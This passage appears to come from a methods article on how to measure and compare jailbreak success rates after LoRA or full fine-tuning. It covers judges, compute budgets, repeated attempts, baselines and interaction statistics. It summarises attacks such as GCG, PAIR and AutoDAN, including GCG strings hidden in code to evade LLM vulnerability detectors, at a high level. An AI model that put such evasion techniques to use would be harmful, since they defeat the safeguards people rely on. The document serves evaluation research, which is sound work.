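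Qwen3-30B's verdicts are probably more accurate for translation, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't check them against independent human labels. The same model also wrote the persuasive prompts and guided PAIR's search, so it was partly judging the success of attacks it had helped create.

### Unequal budgets

In these tests, GCG ran for 250 steps with 512 candidate strings per step, or up to 128,000 evaluations, and then produced one answer for the judge. PAIR got at most nine answers from the target, but it also used a 13-billion-parameter model to rewrite its prompts and a 30-billion-parameter model to score them. GCG can need fewer answers than PAIR but thousands of times more evaluations, so giving both attacks the same number of queries wouldn't equalize the computation they use.

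Changing how many tries each attack gets can reverse a ranking, even between two prompt attacks. On Vicuna, with Qwen3-30B as judge, a rewriting attack given five separate searches of up to five rounds each succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception, given one attempt, succeeded on 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues gave DeepInception five attempts and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack's drop could be due to producing fewer answers, having one starting point instead of five, or both.

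In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure the computation an attack needs by counting arithmetic operations. They estimate that processing L tokens with an N-parameter model takes 2NL operations. For an attempt with a fixed template, they count the operations needed for the target to answer and the judge to read that answer. For PAIR, they add the operations used by the model that rewrites the prompt. Each GCG step adds 128 candidate evaluations and a gradient calculation, which they count as three more passes through the model.

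Each attack ran for up to ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests, with ten random seeds. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after ten steps and, in brackets, the average compute per request needed to reach an ASR of 50%, in trillions of operations.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% (20) | 99% (16) | 99% (8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% (400) | 97% (39) | 94% (23) |
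| Qwen3 4B | 36% (not reached) | 98% (31) | 86% (21) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 67% (189) | 75% (45) | 83% (25) |

GCG took 20 times as much compute on the 7B Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest one, while templates took only 2.8 times as much. Part of GCG's increase comes from running a larger model 131 times per step rather than from better refusal.

The last two rows are more relevant to fine-tuning. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. It resisted PAIR better than the original but was much weaker against GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used natural-language prompts and didn't prepare the model for GCG's strings. With a small compute budget, the original model was safer against PAIR, and SafeRL became safer only as the attack continued.

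Ten steps is very short for GCG, so a low ASR may only mean the search had barely begun. The judge, a compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw the rewritten prompt instead of the original harmful request. In one published example, PAIR started from a request about pirating files and ended by asking how to share open-source software. The model gave a harmless answer, which the judge counted as a successful attack. PAIR is more prone to this drift than GCG, which leaves the request intact, so the judge may have inflated PAIR's ASRs in particular.

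Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning avoids part of the budget problem, because a given number of GCG steps takes about the same compute on a merged LoRA model as on a fully fine-tuned one. The experimenter can use the same budget for each attack across all models. The size of the effect may still depend on that budget, as it did for SafeRL under PAIR, so it helps to report the ASR at several budgets.

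### Many attempts at the same request

When an attack makes repeated attempts, researchers usually count a request as broken if any attempt succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found that this rule was used in a published comparison where an attack that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The first score was based on the best of 392 answers to each request and GCG's on a single answer, so repetition alone could account for much of the gap.

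Two models with the same single-attempt ASR can also have different ASRs when the attacker retries. If one model always answers the same 20 of 100 harmful requests and never answers the rest, while another answers each request 20% of the time, both have a single-attempt ASR of 20%. With 20 attempts per request, the first model stays at 20% and the second reaches about 99%. The second model is worse against a persistent attacker, but the gap comes from repetition and would appear under any attack that gets 20 attempts.

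Fine-tuning may turn some near-certain refusals into uncertain ones, where extra attempts help most. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran the same 440 harmful requests five times on each of several models, with some randomness in the answers. Scores generally varied more between runs for the LoRA-trained models than for their starting models. A shift towards uncertain refusals would produce this variation, although Fraser and colleagues didn't measure the shift directly.

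Judge errors also accumulate over attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, and fine-tuning raises the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. The measured ASR of a single-attempt attack rises by two points, while that of a 20-attempt attack rises from 18% to 46% if the errors are independent. Errors on similar answers are probably correlated, which would make the second rise smaller. Even so, fine-tuning could appear to help a multi-attempt attack like PAIR far more than a GCG attack judged on a single answer, although neither attack ever succeeded.

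Schwinn and colleagues found a related effect with best-of-N, an attack that retries a request with small random changes, up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of the attacks they tested before they corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterward.

### Requests that need no attack

In the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), systems gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of requests with a jailbreak. More than half of the unsafe answers to jailbreak requests could therefore have occurred without the jailbreak.

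Subtracting the plain-request rate, as Meade and colleagues did, can mislead when fine-tuning has changed that rate, because fewer refusals are left for the attack to overcome. If p is the share of plain requests that the model answers, and the attack never spoils one of those answers, the share of refusals that the attack overcomes is

(ASR − p) / (1 − p).

Invented figures show what this changes:

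| | Plain requests | Gradient attack | Prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| After fine-tuning | 40% | 60% | 73% |

Fine-tuning has weakened ordinary refusal but left the effect of each attack on the remaining refusals unchanged. The gradient attack overcomes a third of refusals both before and after fine-tuning, and the prompt attack about 56%. However, the gradient attack's ASR rises by 20 points and the prompt attack's by 13, which makes fine-tuning seem to have helped the gradient attack more. Subtracting the plain rate gives falls of 10 and 17 points, which makes the model seem more resistant to both.

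The formula fails if the attack spoils answers that the model would have given to the plain request. This happened with three systems in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests, and with the models that Pandey and colleagues trained on harmful data. It is safer to record the result for each request and calculate the ASR only on requests that every model in the comparison refuses without the attack. This ASR then applies only to these harder requests.

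The plain requests should also get as many attempts as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B and used Qwen3-30B to judge the answers. The model gave no harmful answers when each request was sent once, but when each was sent 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them. An informal check by hand put that share at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 plain requests from the chat version of the same model, with very high randomness, and measured an ASR of 83%. In an earlier study of those requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88%, with a different judge.

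Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it hasn't failed, and counting the answer as a success raises the ASR of every attack, as well as the rate when no attack is used.

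## When the effect of fine-tuning differs by attack type

Suppose an experimenter has dealt with judges, budgets and plain-request baselines, and trusts four attack success rates (ASRs) from one white-box and one black-box attack, each run before and after fine-tuning. Whether fine-tuning weakened the model more against one attack than the other depends on how the experimenter measures a change in ASR. With 100 requests, the answer is also much less certain than it looks from the four rates.

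### A difference of differences

This table uses invented figures, with 100 requests behind each rate.

| Attack (invented figures) | Before | After | Change in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 5% | 15% | +10 | 3.35 |
| Black-box | 50% | 60% | +10 | 1.50 |

An interaction is the difference between two effects. In percentage points it is

(15 − 5) − (60 − 50) = 0,

so fine-tuning helped both attacks equally.

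The other common measure uses odds, the number of successes per failure. An ASR of p has odds of p/(1 − p). The white-box attack's odds rise from 5/95 to 15/85, a factor of 3.35, and the black-box attack's from 50/50 to 60/40, a factor of 1.5. The interaction is now the ratio of these two odds ratios,

3.35 / 1.5 = 2.24,

where 1 would mean no interaction. Measured this way, fine-tuning helped the white-box attack considerably more.

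Plain ratios of ASRs are less reliable than either, because they depend on whether one counts the attack's successes or its failures. The white-box ASR tripled while the black-box ASR rose by only a fifth, so the white-box change looks larger. But the failure rate fell by about a tenth for the white-box attack (95% to 85%) and by a fifth for the black-box attack (50% to 40%), so the order reverses when one counts failures. Odds ratios don't have this problem, since swapping successes and failures only inverts each ratio.

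The direction of an interaction can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Applied to jailbreaks, an example from Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019), *Stata tip 134*, would have attack A's success rate rise from 5% to 10% after fine-tuning and attack B's from 10% to 19%. B's increase is larger in percentage points (9 against 5), A's is larger as a ratio (2.0 against 1.9), and their odds ratios are the same (2.11). Dow and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction both as a difference and as a ratio unless there is a strong theoretical reason to prefer one.

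Researchers often get the interaction from a logistic regression. With F = 1 after fine-tuning and W = 1 for the white-box attack, the model is

log odds of success = β₀ + β₁F + β₂W + β₁₂FW.

For the invented table, β₁₂ is 0.80, and exp(β₁₂) is the ratio of odds ratios, 2.24. To get the interaction in points, the researcher must convert the model's predictions back into four rates and take the difference of differences, which is zero here. *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (Ai and Norton, 2003) pointed out that the coefficient and the interaction in points can have opposite signs, and that standard software did not test the latter. *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, by Norton, Wang and Ai, reports that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles that used interaction terms in such models, none of which interpreted the coefficient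 correctly.

### One significant effect and one that isn't

An experimenter might instead test each row of the invented table separately. Both rises are exactly ten points, but the white-box rise is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02) and the black-box rise is not (p ≈ 0.16). They differ in significance because an ASR near 50% varies more from sample to sample than one near 5%, so the standard error is about seven points for the black-box rise and four for the white-box rise. The two tests therefore don't show that fine-tuning weakened the model only against white-box attacks.

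Gelman and Stern described this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). The problem goes beyond the arbitrariness of the 0.05 threshold. It also arises when the p-values are far apart, as Gelman explained in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). A result with p = 0.005 lies 2.8 standard errors from zero, and one with p = 0.2 lies 1.3. If they come from two identical experiments, the gap of 1.5 has a standard error of √2, so it is about 1.1 standard errors wide. A gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

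The remedy is to test the interaction itself. In the invented table, the interaction is 0 percentage points with a 95% interval of about ±16, so the white-box attack's true gain could be 16 points larger or smaller than the black-box attack's. The ratio of odds ratios is 2.24, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.4 (p ≈ 0.19). The experiment hasn't established an interaction on either scale, but it hasn't ruled out a large one. These calculations treat all 400 results as independent. A real experiment would use the same 100 requests in every condition, and a paired test or a mixed model can make use of that repetition.

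Two effects may not differ significantly even if they go in opposite directions. *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) gives an example in which the effect of distance was significant in sentences with complex predicates (p = 0.02), but small, in the other direction and not significant in sentences with simple ones (p = 0.61). The difference between the two effects was −0.16 with a standard error of 0.09, which is not significant. In *On not testing the foreign-language effect* (2015), Wickelmaier found that a psychology paper on decisions made in a native or a foreign language had made the same mistake of not testing the difference between effects. He reanalysed its results as ratios of odds ratios, which suit yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a jailbreak succeeds.

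Some AI evaluations do test the interaction. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) compares two annotators' labels with two sets of reference answers to test whether the choice of reference changes the gap between the annotators. The researchers resampled the data many times and recorded the difference between the two gaps each time. The overall difference was 2.95 points, with a 95% interval from 1.97 to 3.87. In Hindi the gap changed sign between the two references, but the researchers claim only that it changed, by 5.27 points, and not that the annotators' order significantly reversed. A jailbreak study could do the same by resampling requests and computing all four ASRs each time, though this would leave out the variation between fine-tuning runs.

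### Floors and ceilings

An ASR can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so an attack that already succeeds 98% of the time can gain at most two percentage points. *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) calls an interaction "mechanical" if it arises only from such limits and "conceptual" if one factor really changes the influence of another. The table shows how many percentage points the ASR gains when fine-tuning doubles the odds of success.

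| ASR before | 2% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR after | 3.9% | 18.2% | 66.7% | 94.7% | 99.0% |
| Gain in points | 1.9 | 8.2 | 16.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

For small changes, the gain in percentage points is about p(1 − p) times the change in log odds, where p is the attack's success rate before fine-tuning. This factor is largest when p is 50%, so fine-tuning will tend to appear to matter most, when measured in points, for the attack whose success rate started closest to 50%.

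Odds ratios remove this distortion but are unreliable when an ASR is close to 0% or 100%. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the ASR was 64% on Llama-3.1 and 100% on two of its fine-tuned versions, with 50 requests each. The odds of a 100% ASR are infinite, so analysts often add half a success and half a failure to each model's results, which here gives an odds ratio of about 57. Adding a tenth of each instead gives about 280. The estimate varies this much because 50 requests are too few to measure such high odds. A model with a true ASR of 99% and one with 99.9% will usually both score 50 out of 50, although their odds differ tenfold.

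Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) made an early comparison of attack types in *HarmLevelBench* but ran into a ceiling effect. They studied quantization, not fine-tuning, by attacking Vicuna 13B and a version compressed with AWQ. They ran each attack afresh on the compressed model and also reused the prompts computed on the original. The table gives ASRs on 56 requests, judged by people and by a GPT model that checked for full compliance.

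| Attack | Judge | Original model | AWQ, attack recomputed | AWQ, attack carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | People | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| PAIR | GPT | 60.7% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| AutoDAN | People | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| AutoDAN | GPT | 23.2% | 17.9% | 23.2% |
| GCG | People | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% |
| GCG | GPT | 41.1% | 26.8% | 62.5% |

Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that quantization makes a model more robust to carried-over attacks but may make it more vulnerable to direct ones. The first claim is right according to the human labels, which show carried-over prompts succeeding less often than recomputed ones by 20 to 23 points for all three attacks. Both versions of each attack start from the same rate on the original model, so this order holds whatever scale is used to measure the change. But the GPT judge's labels reverse the order for GCG, with carried-over prompts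 succeeding far more often than recomputed ones. Prompts fitted to one set of weights can also be expected to lose some effectiveness on another.

The evidence for the second half is weaker. Among these three attacks, only PAIR supports it, and its ASR rose when a GPT judge or a list of refusal phrases scored the answers but fell by nine points when people did. Plain requests also drew more harmful answers after compression (44.6% against 33.9%, by human label), but with only 56 requests, that difference could easily be due to chance.

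The paper gives rates for each attack without intervals or a test of the interaction. A rough test is possible for recomputed PAIR and GCG if the answers are treated as independent. By human label, GCG's ASR fell about 27 points and PAIR's about nine. Because the two attacks started at almost the same ASR, GCG's drop is also larger in odds, but the difference between the drops is borderline in points (p ≈ 0.05) and far from significant in odds (p ≈ 0.37). Both odds ratios depend heavily on the few requests where the attacks failed before compression, three of 56 for PAIR and four for GCG.

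The requests may also have contributed to the ceiling. Belkhiter and colleagues wrote eight requests for each of seven topics, ranging from mild to severe, and rated the four mildest levels as legal and ethical. One request is for a way to stop a Python script, and it isn't clear what would count as a successful jailbreak there.

### Choosing a scale

The right scale depends on the purpose of the comparison. Simonsohn imagines a school that texts parents when a student misses homework, and asks whether this helps strong students less than weak ones. If the researcher wants to know how many more students will get an A, the ceiling on grades is part of the answer, because strong students would have gotten one anyway. If the researcher is using grades to measure involvement in the class, the ceiling hides any increase in strong students' involvement.

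Jailbreak studies divide in the same way. A company deciding whether to release a fine-tuned model cares about the number of extra harmful answers, so percentage points are the right measure. If it expects 1,000 attempts with each attack in the invented table, it should expect 100 more successes from each. The company may still care that the white-box rate tripled, for example if its safety policy sets a maximum of 10%, but that concern is about the rate after fine-tuning, not about an interaction.

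A researcher asking whether fine-tuning damages the model's defences against gradient attacks in particular is using ASR as an indirect measure of something inside the model. Simonsohn recommends the logistic coefficient for questions of this kind, so the ratio of odds ratios is the natural choice, although it doesn't measure the mechanism directly. If fine-tuning reduces every request's refusal margin by the same amount, the two odds ratios will be equal if the gap between the attack's effect and the margin follows a logistic distribution across requests, with the same spread for both attacks. Otherwise, they may differ. In the earlier example of narrow misses, a single internal change raised the gradient attack's ASR from 60% to 70% and the prompt attack's from 10% to 40%. The odds ratios are 1.6 and 6, which would wrongly suggest two different mechanisms.

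Puhani (2008), in *The Treatment Effect, the Cross Difference, and the Interaction Term*, argues for another quantity in the related problem of estimating a treatment's effect from before-and-after data on two groups. This quantity is the difference between the observed rate and the rate the regression would predict without the interaction. In the invented table, the white-box odds without the interaction would have risen by a factor of 1.5, like the black-box odds, giving an ASR of 7.3%. The observed 15% is 7.7 points higher. The difference is easy to interpret because it is in points, but it always has the same sign as β₁₂ and still assumes that "no interaction" means equal odds ratios.

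When a regression includes further predictors, such as the difficulty of each request, the interaction in percentage points varies from request to request. According to Simonsohn, Ai and Norton propose averaging it over all the data, but Greene objects that an average of positive and negative interactions means little. In *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, Greene suggests ways to examine the effects without statistical tests. For jailbreaks, one way would be to graph the predicted ASR for easy, medium and hard requests.

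The experimenter can avoid part of the problem by matching the attacks' success rates before fine-tuning. Dow and colleagues note that when two groups start at different rates, the preferred solution is to find a better-matched comparison group, because the difference and the ratio will then at least agree in sign. For jailbreaks, this means adjusting the attack budgets on the starting model until both attacks succeed about equally often, perhaps 30 to 50% of the time. Whichever attack succeeds more often after fine-tuning has then gained more on every scale. The experimenter should set the budgets with one group of requests and compare the attacks on another, or chance differences in the first group will distort the result. The result also holds only for those budgets, and raising a weak attack to 40% may take far more computing than most attackers would use.

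### Effects in opposite directions

If fine-tuning helps one attack and hinders another, the interaction has the same direction whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. For example, the extra safety training that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested on Qwen3 4B made the model weaker against GCG but stronger against PAIR.

In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) report an even sharper contrast after LoRA training, though not for jailbreaks. They studied language models that label C or C++ code as vulnerable or benign. The attacker uses GCG to compute a string and hides it in the code where it won't change what the program does. The attack succeeds if the model had caught a vulnerable function but now labels it benign.

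They tried to harden Llama-3.1 8B by training it with LoRA on attacked functions labelled "vulnerable", covering all five hiding places. They then ran new GCG searches on the trained model.

| Where the string is hidden | ASR before | ASR after LoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 43.5% | 89.6% |
| Comment | 42.0% | 0.2% |
| Inactive conditional block | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Name of an unused macro | 65.5% | 16.9% |
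| Branch that never runs | 86.7% | 68.2% |
| Any of the five | 99.9% | 96.1% |

Before fine-tuning, the ASRs of the attacks on variable names and comments were within two points of each other. Afterward, one was 46 points higher and the other was 42 points lower, an interaction of 88 points. Averaging over the five attacks would hide this difference. The mean ASR fell from 67% to 35%, but an attacker free to try all five places still succeeded on 96% of the functions.

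Sun and colleagues don't test the interaction, but the gap is so wide that a test for sampling error would add little. Variation between searches and between training runs matters more. When they repeated the variable-name search on the original model with three different sets of functions, the ASR averaged 31.1% with a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so a rise of 46 points is well outside the usual range for that attack. But they trained only one hardened model, and a second LoRA run might have left a different weak spot.

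The before and after columns may also cover different functions. The rates before training match those for the full set of 5,000 functions, but Sun and colleagues tested the trained model on a held-out part of that set. In addition, each ASR counts only the vulnerable functions that the model caught without an attack, and the share it caught fell from 31.0% to 24.7% after training. Neither problem could plausibly produce an 88-point gap, but both could matter for a smaller one.

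The near-zero rates are harder to interpret, because a failed search may have contributed to them. On the original Llama model, comment strings that GCG had computed on a different model succeeded 64.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for strings computed on Llama itself, so the search had evidently missed strings that worked. On another model, the search for variable names improved steadily, but the search for comments stalled at a high loss. LoRA training may have made the detector resistant to comment attacks, or it may have made a difficult search harder. Testing the other model's strings on the hardened detector would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the "after" column covers only newly computed strings.

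All five attacks rely on gradients, so the difference in effect depends on where the attack is hidden, not on whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access. The study shows that LoRA training can make the same model less vulnerable to one attack but more vulnerable to another, even when the training data includes examples of both. Sun and colleagues suggest that training shifted the model's decision boundary and made the model more sensitive to variable names. They don't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, which might have caused the same shift.

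### A large interaction in one model

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares system prompts, the "states" in its title, without changing the models' weights. The researchers gave seven chat models either no persona or one of five personality descriptions, such as conscientious or agreeable. They prepared PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN prompts for 50 AdvBench requests on each model without a persona, then reused those prompts unchanged with every persona. LAA searches for a jailbreak using the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. The table gives ASRs with and without a persona for three cases.

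| Model and persona | PAIR | LAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, conscientious | 4% → 2% | 2% → 58% | 16% → 16% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, agreeable | 4% → 2% | 90% → 52% | 54% → 2% |
| Vicuna 7B, conscientious | 36% → 28% | 96% → 94% | 82% → 82% |

Park and colleagues write that a persona's effect depends on how it interacts with the model and the attack, but they report separate rates and don't test whether the effect differs between attacks. Their one related test, an analysis of variance, found significant differences between personas, but it covered only one model under one attack, so it can't be used to compare attacks.

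For Llama-2 7B, the evidence is strong even so. The conscientious persona raised LAA's ASR by 58 points more than PAIR's, with a rough 95% interval of ±16. This is one of the most extreme results out of 105 combinations of model, attack and persona, but it lies about seven standard errors from zero, so picking it out afterwards can't explain it. (In discussing this case, Park and colleagues give PAIR's change as +4 points, but their full table of results has the fall from 4% to 2%.)

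The interaction disappeared on two other test sets, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, where LAA never succeeded against Llama-2 7B, with or without a persona. Those tests used a list of refusal phrases to judge responses, which could account for some of the change. Still, the interaction measured on 50 AdvBench requests may depend partly on those particular requests.

The wording of the persona also mattered. On Llama-2 13B, LAA's ASR was 14% without a persona and 6% with the original agreeable one, but it averaged 18.4% across ten paraphrases of that persona. A study that tested only the original wording would have wrongly concluded that the persona generally lowers ASR. Fine-tuning studies that train only one model per method face the same risk, because another training run with the same method could give a different result.

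Floors and ceilings also affect these results. PAIR's success rate on Llama-3.1 could fall by at most four points, so the agreeable persona's small effect there doesn't show that resistance to PAIR was unchanged. Park and colleagues did their closer analysis on Llama-2 13B partly because several other models started above 80%. But their summary score for a model's stability, one minus twice the standard deviation of its ASRs across personas, doesn't account for floors or ceilings. Llama-3 8B gets a perfect 1.000 under AutoDAN because the attack never worked, and Vicuna gets 0.977 under LAA because it nearly always did. A fine-tuning study that used such a score couldn't distinguish a model that fine-tuning didn't affect from one on which the attack was too weak or too strong to reveal an effect.

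The three attacks also can't settle how gradient attacks compare with prompt attacks. Park and colleagues label PAIR black-box, LAA grey-box and AutoDAN white-box, but AutoDAN, unlike GCG, doesn't use gradients to choose tokens. They also reused each prompt unchanged, so no attack could adapt to the persona. To apply their design to fine-tuning, a researcher would have to replace the personas with several independently trained versions of each model, add a gradient attack, and recompute every attack for every version.

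## Statistical tests for a difference between attack types

In the invented table, fine-tuning raised a white-box attack's success rate from 5% to 15% and a black-box attack's from 50% to 60%. The interaction, which is the difference between those two increases, was zero, plus or minus 16 percentage points. Tests that compare results on the same request can narrow that margin. But all the results after fine-tuning come from one trained model, and an analysis that doesn't account for this will make the result look more certain than it is.

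### Single rates

The textbook 95% interval for an ASR, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval works better there. For a measured rate p̂ on n requests, with z = 1.96, it is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The 95% Wilson interval contains every possible value of the true ASR that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured ASR, with the standard error calculated from that value. For the invented white-box attack, the interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2% before fine-tuning and from 9.3% to 23.3% after.

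The choice of confidence interval matters most when an attack never works. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S*, tested five jailbreak templates on five models, with 100 prompts for each combination. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave no harmful answers. The paper calls them "immune", but only in the sense that no attack succeeded in these tests. The Wilson interval for 0 successes in 100 attempts has an upper limit of 3.7%.

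A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, fails when an attack never succeeds, because resampling a list of failures can only produce more failures. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) used a bootstrap in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* to calculate intervals for jailbreaks that hide harmful text in images. For attacks that failed on all 313 requests, the printed interval is 0.00 to 0.00. The Wilson interval would go up to 1.2%.

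A two-proportion test compares two rates from separate sets of n requests. If p̄ is the average of the two rates, the test statistic is

z = (p̂₂ − p̂₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n).

The white-box rise has a z of 2.36 and a p of about 0.02 even though the two Wilson intervals overlap, so overlapping intervals don't show that two rates are equal.

### The same requests before and after

When both models get the same requests, only the requests whose result changed give evidence of an effect. Suppose the white-box rise from 5 to 15 successes consists of 12 requests that the attack newly broke and two that the model newly resisted. If fine-tuning had no effect, each of these 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2:

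2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.013.

How strongly a ten-point rise counts as evidence depends on how many requests changed in each direction. With ten requests newly broken and none newly resisted, p would be 0.002. If the black-box rise consists of 25 requests newly broken and 15 newly resisted, p is about 0.15. Readers can't run this test on a paper that reports only the two rates.

Some results change only because models' answers are partly random. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4B the same inputs several times, two answers to the same input got different verdicts 10 to 12% of the time. In one experiment with one answer per request, shrinking the harmful text within the image seemed to raise the ASR by seven points (p = 0.003), but when averaged over three answers, the rise was 1.2 points (p = 0.36).

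Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much repetition helps. If xᵢ is the probability of success on request i, σᵢ² is the variance of a single answer's score around it, and the model answers each request K times, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Repetition shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second answer to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and further answers can bring the reduction to at most two thirds. For jailbreaks, the experimenter should repeat the whole attack, such as a GCG search or a PAIR conversation, because the attack also involves chance. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the model's behaviour.

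### Testing the interaction request by request

McNemar's test covers one attack at a time. To test the interaction, the experimenter can calculate a double difference for each request:

Dᵢ = (white-box after − white-box before) − (black-box after − black-box before),

where each result is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If fine-tuning lets only the white-box attack break a request, D is 1. If it lets both attacks break the request, D is 0. The average of D over all requests is the interaction, and its standard error is √(Var(D)/n). Miller recommends the same paired formula for comparing two models.

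In the invented table, 14 of 100 white-box results changed, with a net rise of 10, so the variance of the white-box change is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The black-box attack had 25 gains and 15 losses, so the variance of its change is 0.40 − 0.10² = 0.39. If the changes under the two attacks are uncorrelated, Var(D) is 0.52 and the standard error is 7.2 points, compared with 8.2 for separate sets of requests.

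Pairing helps more if fine-tuning tends to make the same requests vulnerable to both attacks, because those changes cancel in D. A correlation of 0.3 between the changes would reduce the standard error to about 6.2 points, while a negative correlation would increase it.

A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming a normal distribution. Exchanging the two attacks' labels for a request turns Dᵢ into −Dᵢ, and if fine-tuning affects both attacks alike, these two values should be equally likely. The experimenter flips the sign of each Dᵢ at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed average. The test does assume that the distribution of D is symmetric around zero when there is no interaction.

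A bootstrap gives an interval instead. It resamples the requests many times, keeping all four results for each request together, and calculates the interaction each time. The interval is the middle 95% of those values. Both methods also work when scores are fractions, such as the share of three attempts that succeeded, which McNemar's test isn't designed to handle.

Results that depend on one another must be resampled together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six versions of each question in two of its three test sets and resampled whole questions, because a model tends to answer all six versions alike. Attack results are also grouped when one GCG string is used for 25 requests, because a weak string can fail on all of them. Ignoring such groups can understate the standard error. On a reading test with several questions about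 each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Why a thousand requests to one model are not enough

The results of all these tests generalise from the sampled requests to similar ones, but only for the models tested. A thousand requests to one LoRA model measure that model accurately, but they don't show how much the results would change if the LoRA training were repeated with a new random seed, so they are weak evidence about LoRA in general.

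To compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, the experimenter needs the interaction between method and attack type:

(LoRA white-box − full white-box) − (LoRA black-box − full black-box).

Both methods begin from the same model, so its ASRs cancel out and don't appear. The run-to-run variation in the gap between white-box and black-box ASRs does matter. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of five points for this gap and sampling noise calculated from the rates in the invented table.

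| Runs and requests for each method | Standard error from requests | Standard error from runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 100 requests | 8.2 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| 1 run, 1,000 requests | 2.6 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 5 runs, 200 different requests each | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 runs, 100 different requests each | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

The last three designs use the same number of attacks, but spreading them over ten runs instead of one cuts the error by more than half. With one run and 1,000 requests, a researcher who ignored variation between runs would report a margin of error of about ±5 points, when the real margin is about ±15.

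The simplest valid analysis computes one number for each run, its white-box ASR minus its black-box ASR, and uses a t-test to compare the average for LoRA runs with the average for fully fine-tuned runs. With five runs per method, the gap between the averages must exceed 2.31 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, rather than the usual 1.96, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

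Two runs with similar results give some reassurance, but they are too few to estimate the variation between seeds well. Kaplan repeated three LoRA fine-tunings with a second seed, and in all three the results agreed within their margins of error. In one case, a measure of good behaviour fell by 12.1 points in one run and 12.4 in the other. But when a standard deviation is estimated from two runs, its 95% interval extends from about half the estimate to 32 times the estimate. With five runs, the interval extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

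If a study uses only one starting model, more runs can show how LoRA affects that model, but not whether it affects other models similarly.

### A model with requests and runs together

A mixed-effects logistic regression can include both kinds of variation. For request i and fine-tuning run j, the log odds that an attack succeeds are

β₀ + β₁M + β₂W + β₃MW + uᵢ + vᵢW + rⱼ + sⱼW.

The terms are:

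- M is 1 for LoRA and 0 for full fine-tuning. W is 1 for the white-box attack and 0 for the black-box attack.
- β₀ gives the log odds for the black-box attack on a fully fine-tuned model, for a typical request and run.
- β₁ is the difference that LoRA makes under the black-box attack.
- β₂ is the difference between the two attacks on a fully fine-tuned model.
- β₃ is the interaction: the effect of LoRA under the white-box attack minus its effect under the black-box attack.
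- uᵢ describes how easy request i is to break, and vᵢ describes how much easier or harder it is for the white-box attack in particular.
- rⱼ describes how vulnerable run j is overall, and sⱼ describes how far its gap between attacks departs from the average for its method.

The regression estimates a single value for each β. It treats u, v, r and s as random effects, drawn from normal distributions with mean zero, and estimates how widely each varies.

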